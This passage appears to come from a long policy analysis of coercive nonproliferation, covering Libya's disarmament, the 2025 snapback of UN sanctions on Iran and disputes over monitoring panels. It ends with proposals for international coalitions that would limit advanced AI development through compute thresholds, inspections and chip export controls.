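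The air campaign soon went beyond defending cities. In April the American, British and French leaders wrote that their mandate did not include removing Gaddafi by force, but that they could not imagine Libya's future with him in power. NATO kept striking his forces as the rebels advanced. In October its aircraft hit his convoy as he fled the city of Sirte, and rebels caught and killed him.

Scholars disagree about whether the intervention in Libya broke the 2003 bargain. Pauly says the United States and Britain reneged on it, while Cebul and colleagues say only that the United States arguably did. In the coercers' defence, they intervened because of an uprising, not weapons, and Gaddafi had enjoyed more than seven years of relief. That distinction may not matter much to another leader thinking of disarming, who wants to know whether keeping his weapons would keep him alive.

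Thompson's argument that support from governments with differing interests signals limited aims also looks weaker after Libya. Arab governments had different interests from the Western powers, but their support helped give the campaign the authority it needed, and they did not restrain it afterwards. Many of them disliked Gaddafi and had no stake in his survival.

Within days of the first strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the United States had tricked Libya into disarming with promises of security and better relations, and had then attacked. In January 2016, after North Korea's fourth nuclear test, its state news agency cited Iraq as well, saying that both governments had been destroyed after giving up their nuclear programmes.

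North Korea had already tested two bombs before 2011, so Libya can't explain why it built them. North Korea's statements about Libya were also useful propaganda for a government that wanted to keep its weapons. In 2018, when the American national security adviser, John Bolton, proposed Libya as a model for disarming North Korea, Pyongyang threatened to cancel Kim Jong Un's summit with President Trump, but Kim still attended. Libya's fate seems to have changed the terms North Korea would consider without ending its willingness to talk.

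Other governments have taken the same risk. Iran accepted the 2015 deal less than four years after Gaddafi's death. Pauly counts concessions in 15 of 21 attempts to coerce proliferators, although he includes partial and temporary ones. Still, a target needs some reason to think complying will leave it better off.

### Making relief harder to withhold

Governments have tried several devices to provide that reason, and the Libyan case includes some of the most successful.

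Written conditions for ending the pressure help only if no hostile member can decide whether the target has met them. Resolution 687 had such conditions but left the decision to the Council. Under resolution 1192, a report from the secretary-general was enough to suspend the sanctions. Another option is an expiry date, such as the twelve-month limit on the Council's 2000 arms embargo against Ethiopia and Eritrea. But a single friend of the target can then end the pressure before the target has complied, as the table's third row shows.

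In staged relief, each side gives up a little at a time, so neither loses much if the other cheats. The 1994 deal with North Korea worked this way. Millar and colleagues report that the United States fell behind on its promised fuel oil, partly because of Republican opposition in Congress, while North Korea secretly worked on enriching uranium. They now propose easing some sanctions in exchange for a verified freeze on North Korea's programme. The advantage is that both sides could reverse these steps. If a government instead ships its uranium abroad in exchange for sanctions relief, it can't easily get the uranium back, even though a president can reimpose the sanctions in a day.

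Holding money in escrow with a third party can make each stage more believable. Libya put the Lockerbie compensation into an account from which 40% would go to the victims' families when the UN sanctions ended, another 40% when the United States lifted its trade sanctions, and the rest when it took Libya off its list of states that sponsor terrorism. The families therefore had a reason to press their own government for relief. But the third party must be able to resist the coercer. In 2023 the United States let $6 billion of Iran's oil money move to Qatar in a deal to free five American prisoners. Pauly writes that after Hamas attacked Israel, the United States pressed Qatar to freeze the money again before Iran had used any of it.

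A guarantee by other states is the most ambitious device and the hardest to make believable. When Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain pledged to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later, and the other two did not go to war over it. A guarantor needs its own reason to defend the target, as China has with North Korea. A 1961 treaty commits China to North Korea's defense.

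Even a firm guarantee against invasion might not have saved Gaddafi, because the war that overthrew him began with an uprising. To reassure a leader like him completely, a coalition would have to promise not to intervene whatever he did to his own people. Few governments could defend that promise in public, and a target would be right to doubt they would keep it.

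## Who can authorise enforcement when the Security Council is split

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran includes a mechanism, known as snapback, that makes punishment harder to withhold than relief. Its rules are in Security Council resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal. Since France, Germany and Britain triggered snapback in August 2025, the Council's permanent members have disagreed about whether UN sanctions on Iran are in force.

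### How snapback works

The Western governments that negotiated with Iran expected to lift UN sanctions early in the deal. If Iran later cheated, they would need a new resolution to restore them, and Russia or China could veto it. Snapback gets round this in four steps, which United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions* summarises:

1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of what it considers "significant non-performance".
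2. The notification starts a period of thirty days.
3. The Council votes on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief.
4. Unless that resolution passes, the old sanctions return automatically when the thirty days end.

This reverses the usual effect of the veto.

| | Ordinary sanctions | Snapback |
|---|---|---|
| What the Council votes on | Imposing sanctions | Continuing relief |
| Effect of one veto | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
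| Effect of doing nothing | No sanctions | Sanctions return |

A permanent member can normally protect the target alone by vetoing enforcement. Under snapback, it needs nine votes and no veto from the other four permanent members.

In the previous section's example, five states each judge correctly 90% of the time. The gap between p and q was 59 percentage points both under an ordinary vote, where all five had to agree to punish, and under snapback, where all five had to agree to stop the punishment. Snapback therefore strengthens the threat and weakens the promise by the same amount.

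But the Western governments wanted snapback because they did not expect Russia and China to judge as the other members would. If one of the five permanent members always protects the target, an ordinary vote never produces sanctions, so the gap is zero, compared with about 66 points under snapback.

Iran had some protection against misuse of the process for restoring UN sanctions. Only participants in the 2015 nuclear deal could start it, which is largely why the Council rebuffed the United States when it tried in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. The power to restore sanctions was also due to expire with the rest of resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025.

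### How the sanctions came back

That expiry date put pressure on the Europeans as well as on Iran, because they would lose their strongest threat once it passed. In the summer of 2025 they offered to postpone it if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. They notified the Council on 28 August. The *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers* (German Federal Foreign Office, 2025) presents this process as resting on the Council's unanimous endorsement of the deal ten years before.

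On 19 September a resolution to continue the sanctions relief won only four of the Council's fifteen votes. A week later a resolution to extend the deal and resolution 2231 for six months also won four. Its sponsors wanted more time for talks and welcomed the inspection agreement that Iran had just signed in Cairo, according to Iran Watch's *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the UN Security Council vote* (2025). Both resolutions fell well short of the nine votes needed to pass, so the veto made no difference, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

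Snapback brought six resolutions from 2006 to 2010 back into force. Besides the arms embargo and asset freezes described earlier, they impose travel bans, forbid Iran to use ballistic missile technology and let states seize prohibited cargoes, according to an American statement reproduced by Iran Watch. They also require Iran to suspend all enrichment, a demand it had refused for seven years.

Snapback also made sanctions relief harder to obtain, because lifting the sanctions now takes a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. This puts Iran in much the same position as Iraq was under resolution 687.

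### Whether the sanctions legally exist

Russia and China say the Europeans had no right to start the process. At a Council meeting in March 2026, the Russian representative argued that the Europeans and the Americans had forfeited that right by their own "chronic violations". The United States had left the deal while Iran was complying, and in October 2023 the Europeans kept sanctions that the deal required them to lift. The argument has a respectable basis in the 1971 Namibia opinion, in which the International Court of Justice held that a party that doesn't fulfil its own obligations can't keep the rights it claims to derive from the same relationship.

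On the day of the notification, the Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) also objected that the Europeans had violated the deal's dispute mechanism, which sends complaints to a joint commission before they reach the Council. The Europeans answer that they started that process in January 2020 and that years of talks failed to settle the dispute.

Russia and Iran also argue that the question has lapsed. Iran declared all the provisions of resolution 2231 terminated on 18 October 2025 (Iran Watch, *Press Statement on the Expiration of United Nations Security Council Resolution 2231*, 2025). Russian diplomats told the Council that it had finished considering the Iranian nuclear issue on that date (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). But paragraph 9 of the resolution cancels the expiry if the old sanctions have already returned,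 and on the Western account they returned three weeks earlier. The argument from expiry therefore works only if the snapback was invalid for some other reason.

The Western case rests on the wording of Resolution 2231, which lets any state participating in the nuclear deal notify the Council. Britain, France and Germany never left the deal. The notifying state only has to believe that Iran is seriously in breach, and by August 2025 few governments could doubt that Iran had gone far beyond the deal's limits on enrichment.

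The Western case looks stronger on the text than the Russian and Chinese one, but Russia and China's complaint about fairness is serious. The General Assembly or the Security Council could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, but it would not be binding.

Meanwhile, each government decides for itself whether the UN sanctions against Iran are in force. UN officials treat them as in force, and so does Canada, which turns Council decisions into domestic law by regulation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada announces implementation of UN sanctions against Iran over nuclear proliferation activities* (2025). A Canadian exporter can therefore break the law with a sale that Russia and China consider legitimate. Dawn's *US clashes with Russia and China at UN over Iran* reports that Iran's ambassador said his country would not recognise any attempt to enforce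 the sanctions.

Russia and China voted for the original sanctions on Iran and for snapback, but they now oppose using them. On the hopeful view, Council approval reassures a target because governments with different interests have agreed to it, but Iran can learn little from those old votes about what the United States intends today. Russia and China's present opposition also leaves Iran with partners, so it is less encircled.

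### A committee without a chair and a panel without members

The restored resolutions revived the 1737 Committee, which includes all fifteen Council members, oversees the sanctions and must report every 90 days. Russia and China have prevented it from working by refusing to agree on a chair. Pakistan's representative complained in March that the dispute was also delaying the choice of chairs for the Council's other committees.

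The United States held the Council's presidency that month and scheduled a meeting on the committee for 12 March (News, *US accuses Russia, China of blocking UN sanctions body to 'protect' Tehran*, 2026). Russia forced a vote on whether to hold it and lost 11 to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. No member can veto procedural questions, so Russia and China could not stop the Council from discussing the committee, although they could block the committee itself.

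The resolutions also provided for a panel of independent experts to investigate violations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed members, but the panel never started work because the Council must agree on appointments by consensus, according to *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026).

On 17 September 2026 the Council voted on an American proposal to extend the panel's mandate for a year. The count was again 11 to 2, with the same two abstentions, but this vote was not procedural, so Russia and China vetoed the proposal by voting against it. The designers of snapback had protected the sanctions from the veto, but not the mandate of the experts who were supposed to monitor them.

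Each side accused the other of bad faith. *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (The Siasat Daily, 2026) reports that the American representative, Jennifer Locetta, said the experts would have exposed banned dealings between Iran and its partners, while the Russian ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said Washington had chosen confrontation. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, later alleged that Russia had sent Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025. If he is right, Russia vetoed an investigation that would have covered its own conduct. But he represents a government at war with Iran, and other states would have had more reason to believe the charge if a UN panel had made it.

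### How willing states replaced the North Korea panel

Russia had already vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea in March 2024. Thirteen Council members voted for renewal and China abstained. Russia had wanted an expiry date for the sanctions themselves, which would have let North Korea's friends on the Council end them by vetoing an extension. Iran's friends lacked that advantage under snapback because a veto could not stop the sanctions from returning.

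That October eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team outside the UN. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and five European states joined the United States, South Korea and Japan. The team's first report, in May 2025, covered North Korea's military cooperation with Russia, including the transfer of at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024. Its second, in October 2025, covered cyber theft and North Korean IT workers abroad.

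| | UN expert panel | Team of willing states |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the investigators | The Council, by consensus | The participating governments |
| Where evidence comes from | Governments and the panel's own inquiries | Mainly the participants and public sources |
| Standing of its findings | They go to a committee that can add names to the UN list | None within the UN |
| Who can end it | Any permanent member | The participants |

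The team still has access to most of the evidence that the UN panel had, because much of the panel's information came from the same governments. It also lets those governments coordinate their own sanctions, and it can publish findings about Russia without Russian consent. In 2018 the United States accused Russia of pressing the UN panel to rewrite a report that described Russian violations.

The loss of neutrality is harder to make up. The UN panel's accusations against North Korea were more convincing because it had a Chinese and a Russian member, who were less inclined to make them. Every member of the new team is an ally or close partner of the United States. North Korea has dismissed the team as a political tool, as it would probably have dismissed any monitor, but uncommitted governments now have more reason to agree with North Korea.

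The sanctions get their legal force from the Council's resolutions, so the team does not weaken it. But the team can't add a name to the UN list, and other states have no duty to answer its questions.

### The American plan for Iran

After a veto, the General Assembly holds a debate but can't overturn the result. At the debate on 1 October 2026, Waltz said the United States would form its own panel on Iran and invite others to join. JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel* reports that he did not explain how it would work. The Siasat Daily mentions one possibility, a monitoring team with France, Germany and Britain, modelled on the one for North Korea.

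Such a panel would start from a weaker position than the North Korean team. Governments dispute how well North Korea's sanctions work, but they broadly accept that the Council imposed them. Russia and China deny that there are any UN sanctions on Iran to monitor. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts' mandate*, Britain's ambassador insisted that the sanctions still bind every UN member, but conceded that losing the panel would make the Council's work harder.

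A larger group of states has promised to enforce the sanctions in the meantime. Daily Baltic's *Lithuania joins statement backing UN sanctions on Iran* (2026) reports that participants in the Proliferation Security Initiative issued a joint statement on the first anniversary of the sanctions' return, and that Lithuania's Foreign Ministry said it had joined. The Iranian news agency Mehr, citing the Canadian government's website, lists 56 signatories, a little under half of the states that endorse the initiative. The signatories promised to block nuclear and missile supplies, keep the necessary legal powers, share information quickly and support interdictions.

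The signatories include Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which have the world's three largest shipping registers. Interdiction at sea often depends on permission from the state whose flag a ship flies, so these three matter more than their size suggests. China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates have not signed. Companies in Dubai, Hong Kong and Turkey are among those most exposed to further American sanctions over Iran's hidden banking networks, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). The coalition therefore lacks states through which much of the money seems to move.

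The signatories also welcomed Operation Economic Outcast, which Steptoe describes as an expanding US Treasury campaign. In November 2026 that campaign added 30 exchange houses, front companies and other facilitators to the American sanctions list. The signatories endorsed UN measures and an American campaign in one document, which made it harder for Iran to tell which demands it would have to meet, and whom it would have to satisfy, to get relief.

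### Other grounds for a right to enforce

If a divided Council can't approve enforcement, states may claim the right to enforce on other grounds. The simplest is prior consent, the argument that states don't need to be asked again about terms they have already accepted. Iran joined the NPT, accepted inspections and negotiated a deal that included snapback, and Russia and China voted for the resolution that contained it.

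Consent has limits as a basis for enforcement, however. Iran agreed to snapback under heavy economic pressure, as part of a bargain that included American sanctions relief. A rule based only on consent would also punish governments that joined the NPT and broke it but spare those that never joined, which would reward governments for refusing to make promises.

A fair procedure for establishing the facts is another source of legitimacy. None of the 35 members of the IAEA's board has a veto, so Russia and China can vote against a finding but can't block it on their own. This gives the board's findings an authority that an American statement lacks. The board found Iran in breach in June 2025 and reported it to both the Security Council and the General Assembly in September 2026, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. But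 the board can't order sanctions or force. The General Assembly can recommend collective measures when the Council is deadlocked, under a procedure it adopted in 1950, but it can't require them either.

In a November 2026 statement responding to the board, Iran, Russia and China said full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats had ended and Iran had received credible guarantees against more. The four Western governments replied, in effect, that a state cannot suspend its inspection agreement unilaterally. Both positions have some merit, and a fair finding that Iran is in breach does not settle what other states owe it once it complies.

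Governments also justify enforcement by its results. After NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 without Council approval, an independent commission called the campaign "illegal but legitimate", partly because it had ended the oppression of Kosovo's Albanians. But a government has to decide before it knows the results, and if it wants to act, it has a strong incentive to predict good ones.

### Making governments answer for being wrong

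The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane tried to solve this problem in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), written soon after the invasion of Iraq. By preventive force they mean military action against a harm that is neither under way nor imminent, which covers most attacks on nuclear programmes. They want to protect weak countries from unjustified attacks without leaving everyone exposed to the dangers of inaction.

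Under their scheme, a government that wants to use preventive force would first present its evidence to the Security Council. It would also agree to let an impartial body examine afterwards whether its claims were true and its conduct proportionate. If they were not, it would face penalties, such as paying compensation. States that had blocked action would also have to answer for doing so if the threat proved real. If the Council failed to act, the government could take its case to a coalition of democratic states, which would be subject to similar checks.

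A simplified calculation shows how liability could discourage weak cases. Let t be the government's own estimate of the chance that the threat is real, B the benefit of removing a real threat and F the penalty if the threat proves false. Leaving aside the cost of the war itself, the government gains by acting only if

t × B > (1 − t) × F.

If B is 100 and there is no penalty, any suspicion is enough to justify enforcement. With a penalty of 100, the government must be more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 300, more than 75% sure. A government that accepts the larger penalty also gives others a reason to believe its evidence.

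Iraq in 2003 is the obvious test, and the scheme would have improved on what happened in two ways. An assessor would have had a clear basis for finding against the invaders, because Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons. A coalition of democracies might not have approved the war at all, since France and Germany opposed it.

The penalty can be hard to collect from a powerful state. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States owed reparations to Nicaragua, and the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. A powerful state might accept liability because it wants allies for its next campaign, but it could also accept liability before the war and then refuse to pay.

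Preventive attacks can also destroy the evidence needed to judge them. Nobody can know what Iraq would have done with the Osiraq reactor if Israel had not bombed it, and the strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026 ended most of the inspections an assessor would rely on.

A coalition of democracies would also do little to reassure the target. Its approval would be informative if it included countries such as India and Brazil, which both abstained in the vote on the Libyan intervention. But it would leave out China and Russia, the powers with the greatest stake in the survival of the governments in North Korea and Iran. The scheme mostly protects countries against attacks based on bad evidence. It does much less for a leader who has a weapons programme and is wondering whether he will survive giving it up, because if the attackers overthrow him, the compensation will go to his successors.

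### States that forbid weapons they keep

Mehr complains that the anniversary statement ignores Israel's nuclear arsenal and that Israel was among the signatories. The complaint is self-serving, but proliferators are in fact treated inconsistently. The Security Council condemned the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests of 1998 without imposing sanctions. Ten years later the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main restriction on nuclear trade. The NPT obliges the five permanent members to negotiate disarmament in good faith, and all of them still have nuclear weapons.

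Defenders of the present rules point out that Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so they broke no promise under it. That is a good legal defence, but it is morally weak because their bombs are as dangerous as anyone else's. A better defence is that the rules also serve countries without nuclear weapons. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand signed the anniversary statement, and they can't easily be accused of protecting a nuclear monopoly because all three have joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

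The United States has also stopped the nuclear weapons programmes of friends, including South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on its protection. The charge that enforcement is pure favouritism is therefore too strong, although Israel remains a large exception.

If coercers spare friendly violators but never punish a government that complies, q, the chance of punishment after complying, stays low. The larger effect of such selective enforcement is to raise V, the value of the weapon, because a government that gives up its programme may have to live beside a rival that kept its own. The Council acknowledged this link in 1991, when resolution 687 described Iraq's disarmament as a step towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, but it has never imposed sanctions on Israel over its arsenal.

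## How a coalition against a rogue AI project could form

Governments have struggled to enforce limits on Iran's nuclear program even with a treaty, inspectors and Security Council resolutions. They have none of these for artificial intelligence (AI). No treaty forbids a government or company to train a more capable system, and no international agency has the right to inspect the computers it would use. A rogue AI project is one in which a state or firm develops AI beyond a limit that other states regard as binding, so a coalition would have to agree on a limit before it could call any project rogue.

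Most proposals for such a coalition concern superintelligence, AI that would be substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, and experts disagree about how soon anyone could and how dangerous it would be. The most detailed plan is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). MIRI's researchers think that superintelligence built with present methods could lead to human extinction. The treaty would have the United States and China lead a group of states in halting progress towards it, possibly for decades.

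### A member, an outsider or a firm

Coercion is easiest to justify against a state that joined the agreement and broke it, because that state had accepted the rules and the inspections, as Iran did under the NPT. Under the MIRI draft, the agreement's governing council could order closer monitoring of such a state, make it give up computer hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force.

A state that never joined a treaty is not bound by it, just as India and Pakistan are not bound by the NPT. Against such a state, the draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and argues that the speed and scale of the danger may justify acting first. Many governments would dispute that, because Article 51 refers to an armed attack and a training run is not one.

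To leave the draft agreement, a member must give twelve months' notice and, within that time, hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Scher and colleagues cite the UN sanctions on North Korea as a precedent for pressuring a state that has left a treaty. The Security Council imposed those sanctions, but the draft would let a single member act.

The third possible target is a firm that its own government will not stop. The draft makes each government responsible for what happens in its territory, so a member that protects such a firm is in breach. If the government never joined, the coalition can still act against the firm's suppliers and staff. MIRI suggests, in a post on states that stay outside, that members forbid their citizens and companies to fund, equip, teach or work for banned projects anywhere, and that researchers who move abroad to continue should risk arrest. These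 measures could hurt a firm badly because it needs foreign chips, customers and engineers, but they would work much less well if its country makes its own chips or has a large market.

### What the members would have to fear

States might join a coalition because they fear that humans will lose control of AI, that a rival will use it to dominate them, or that terrorists will get hold of it. Each fear leads to a different coalition. Loss of control threatens everyone, including the builder, so even rivals have a reason to cooperate. Fear of a rival's dominance tends to produce two hostile camps. Fear of terrorists unites governments against small groups but leaves those governments free to keep building AI.

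MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) models its coalition on wartime alliances. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan, and the United States and Iran fought on the same side against the Islamic State in Iraq. In the essay's scenario, one of the two leading AI powers becomes fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other has enough doubt to hesitate.

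The examples show that enemies can cooperate, but in each the common enemy was already fighting. Churchill embraced the Soviet Union after Germany had invaded it. A coalition against superintelligence would have to form based on a forecast. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of the AI researchers who answered saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. That figure is alarming, but most of the respondents put the chance below 10%.

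Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that fear of a rival should also lead to cooperation. People who want the United States to race for superintelligence assume that it would give the winner a decisive military advantage, including the power to undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents. If they are right, China and Russia would have reason to attack American data centres before the United States finished building it. A system that could defeat a superpower would also endanger its own builders if they lost control of it, and would give whoever controlled it enormous power at home.

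A government that accepted all this would prefer joint restraint to a race, and would race only if it expected others to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side would race whatever the other did. If they are right, a coalition needs good inspections more than heavy punishments, because its members would not want to cheat if they knew nobody else was.

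They add that inspections have worked best for weapons that are easy to tell apart from civilian goods and are not part of the ordinary economy, and expect a superintelligence project to meet both conditions. That looks doubtful, since most large data centres are commercial and the leading developers sell their models to the public. The argument also holds only if leaders believe that winning would be nearly as dangerous as losing. MIRI expects unlimited wealth and power to tempt some powerful actors whatever the risk, so it wants a coalition that can physically stop them.

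### A limit that inspectors can check

The MIRI draft limits training by the number of floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs while training a model. It bans new training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would cover new runs of a size that a company has already completed. Owners could keep using existing models.

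The number of training operations is an imperfect measure of danger. Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and the amount needed for a given ability has been falling by about two thirds a year as methods improve. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²³ in five years, which is below the level the draft bans. The draft therefore also prohibits research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips.

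According to MIRI, the agreement's technical staff could also change the threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would last thirty days unless the governing council objected. This would help the limit keep up with the technology, but a project that was lawful when a government began it could be forbidden before it was finished.

Detecting a large training run is feasible, because it takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that use a lot of electricity. The draft would require any cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies would search for hidden clusters through sales records, power use and whistleblowers, and members would offer the whistleblowers asylum. Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. With the methods of 2025, training a model requires much faster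 connections between chips than running a finished one, so slow cables could limit a cluster to permitted uses.

The IAEA already does something similar for nuclear material, using more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals worldwide. Research is harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They propose interviews and resident auditors, but concede that a handful of people working on a different approach with ordinary computers might escape notice.

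The draft also allows lighter monitoring of military and intelligence data centres, where a government would be most likely to hide a secret project. States often demand such exceptions before joining a coalition. Wei notes that the first Western sanctions on Russia in 2022 exempted Belgium's diamond imports, France's uranium imports and Italy's exports of luxury goods.

After finding a forbidden project, the coalition has to establish who is responsible for it. A company in one country can employ someone in a second who operates chips in a third. The draft holds all three governments responsible, which closes a loophole but could penalise a host country that did not know about the project. Much of the evidence would come from American and Chinese intelligence, and smaller members would have trouble checking it. After the false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003, they might be slow to accept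 it.

### Who decides, and how quickly

The agreement's Executive Council would at first have two members, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues keep it small so it can act quickly. A government accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with up to ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the council then ordered an inspection, the government would have to open the site within 24 hours.

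The Stimson Center, an American research institute, argues for speed in its account of the Security Council's 2025 debate on AI. It points out that many UN procedures date from the era of telegrams, while AI changes faster than diplomats can reach consensus.

But the Executive Council can order an inspection only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own sites. The Security Council has the same problem, with five vetoes instead of two. The draft compensates by giving both governments all the data that the technical staff collect and by letting them run their own investigations. Each could then discover that the other was cheating, but could not send in the coalition's inspectors to prove it unless the other agreed. Other members would have less protection from inspection, since the two powers could agree to inspect each of them up to twenty times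 a year.

### Protective Actions

Article XII of the draft allows members to use force when there is credible evidence that a state or anyone else is working towards superintelligence in breach of the limits, or is about to. Except in emergencies, members must first try milder measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. The forceful measures, which the draft calls Protective Actions, include sabotage by cyberattack, the seizure of chips and military strikes on hardware or facilities.

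The draft places several restrictions on these actions:

- They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort.
- The attacker may not use them as a pretext to take territory or resources, or to change the target's government.
- It must publish a statement that names the activities and facilities it is targeting and the conditions under which it will stop.
- It must stop once the coalition certifies that the activity has ended, the target verifiably gives up or destroys the equipment, or the attacker itself concludes that the threat is over.
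- The Executive Council reviews each action and can penalise one that breaks these rules.

On paper, this is a better assurance than Iraq received in 1991. The target knows what it has to give up, and the rules exclude demanding a change of government, a demand that ruined the bargain with Saddam Hussein.

The decision rule is much weaker than the end condition. Any member may attack without a vote, and the review comes afterwards. If the Executive Council reviews attacks by consensus, as it does inspections, the United States and China can each block a finding against itself. The members also agree in advance not to retaliate against an attack that meets the requirements. In practice, this could amount to unilateral enforcement that a coalition has approved in advance. Buchanan and Keohane's scheme, described earlier, would at least make the attacker present its evidence before attacking.

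Scher and colleagues offer the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the June 2025 strikes on Iran as precedents. Both damaged weapons-related sites, but Iraq then kept inspectors out for almost four years, and Iran suspended most inspections. Losing inspections would hurt an AI coalition more, because its whole system depends on knowing where the chips are and how they are being used.

The agreement as a whole has no expiry date. Under the proposal, members could lift the restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving the problem of keeping AI systems under control and experts agree that the methods work. The proposal leaves the details open. A state that complies could therefore avoid attack and still not know when, or whether, it could resume development.

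### Rivals who threaten each other's projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect great powers to restrain one another without most of these arrangements, by threatening sabotage. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. In a reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an advantage nobody could overcome. As Delaney restates the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the threatened attacks could range from hacking a data centre to bombing it or its power supply.

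Such a system needs no treaty and no vote, so a veto can't stop it. But each government decides for itself which foreign projects are a threat. The target may not know what will provoke a response until it has already done it, and nobody has promised to leave it alone if it shows restraint. To reduce these dangers, the summary *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* proposes that governments build data centres far from cities, let rivals see what happens inside them and announce in advance how they would escalate. Two rivals that did all this would already have something close to the limits and inspections of an agreement.

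The strategy includes cooperation against terrorists, since every government has an interest in keeping dangerous AI from them. States would jointly secure AI chips and models, much as they guard uranium and the ingredients of chemical weapons. This coalition is easier to form because no member has to give up its own AI projects. MIRI objects that it lets the superpowers continue theirs, and cites the AI policy researcher Helen Toner on how hard it is to contain dangerous AI while the most advanced systems keep improving. The falling cost of training supports this objection, because a small group may later be able to do work that needs a giant data centre today.

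### Starting without the superpowers

The AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI propose a coalition of middle powers, meaning countries with wealth and influence but no realistic chance of winning a race to superintelligence. They argue that without a coalition, these countries can only side with one superpower and hope that it respects their independence after it wins.

The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Members would then restrict exports of AI hardware to non-members and imports of AI services from them. They would also agree in advance on a series of limits and a penalty for crossing each one. All members would impose these penalties together, starting with tighter export controls and escalating to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they would claim a right of self-defence.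 The hope is that each superpower would eventually join to weaken its rival.

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, says the plan is honest about what it would take. He objects that it has no off-ramps and that any member would gain greatly by defecting. The United States, for example, could break up the group by offering one member cheap access to its AI systems or threatening another's exports. Leicht also thinks that no American government would let foreigners dictate its AI policy, and that campaigning for such a coalition discredits AI safety work in the United States.

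Middle powers have alternatives to joining a coalition. Forethought, a research organisation, advises them to use the United States' need for their help against China as leverage. In a scenario from the British think tank Chatham House, they commit fully to one superpower in return for access and security. A government that can strike such a bargain has less reason to take risks for a coalition, but it would have to trust the superpower to keep its word after the superpower no longer needed its help.

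### Leverage through chips

The middle powers' greatest leverage comes from their place in the supply chain for AI chips. The table shows who controls each part of that chain, according to MIRI.

| Product | Main suppliers | Governments that would have to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designs | Mostly Nvidia | United States |
| Finished processors | Almost all from TSMC | Taiwan |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the smallest circuits | ASML alone | Netherlands |
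| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | South Korea and United States |

A country needs all four to make the best chips, so a coalition could stop new production by completely cutting off any one of them. A product with a single supplier is therefore the most useful target. The Dutch government could cut off lithography machines by itself, but South Korea and the United States would both have to withhold memory, because either could replace the other's sales.

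These measures take effect at different speeds. A ban on finished chips immediately stops a country's data centres from growing, while a country that can no longer buy lithography machines can keep using the ones it has. Neither measure removes the chips a country already owns, although these wear out and become obsolete over the years. MIRI thinks no outsider could produce state-of-the-art chips if the United States, China and their close allies all took part. The coalition would be much weaker without China, which is trying to build every part of the chip supply chain at home. MIRI says China's progress is slow.

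The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the obvious model, because it too consists of the few countries that can make specialised equipment. The comparison holds best for a small state that has to import everything. It breaks down in other respects:

- The amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays much the same, while the computing needed for a given level of AI keeps falling.
- Nobody can enrich uranium over the internet, but a customer can rent chips in another country, so suppliers must also watch their own data centres.
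- Chips have many more ordinary uses than centrifuges, and refusing to sell them costs the supplier more.
- Nuclear suppliers mainly restrain their customers. The United States is both a leading AI supplier and the home of firms likely to cross the limit first.

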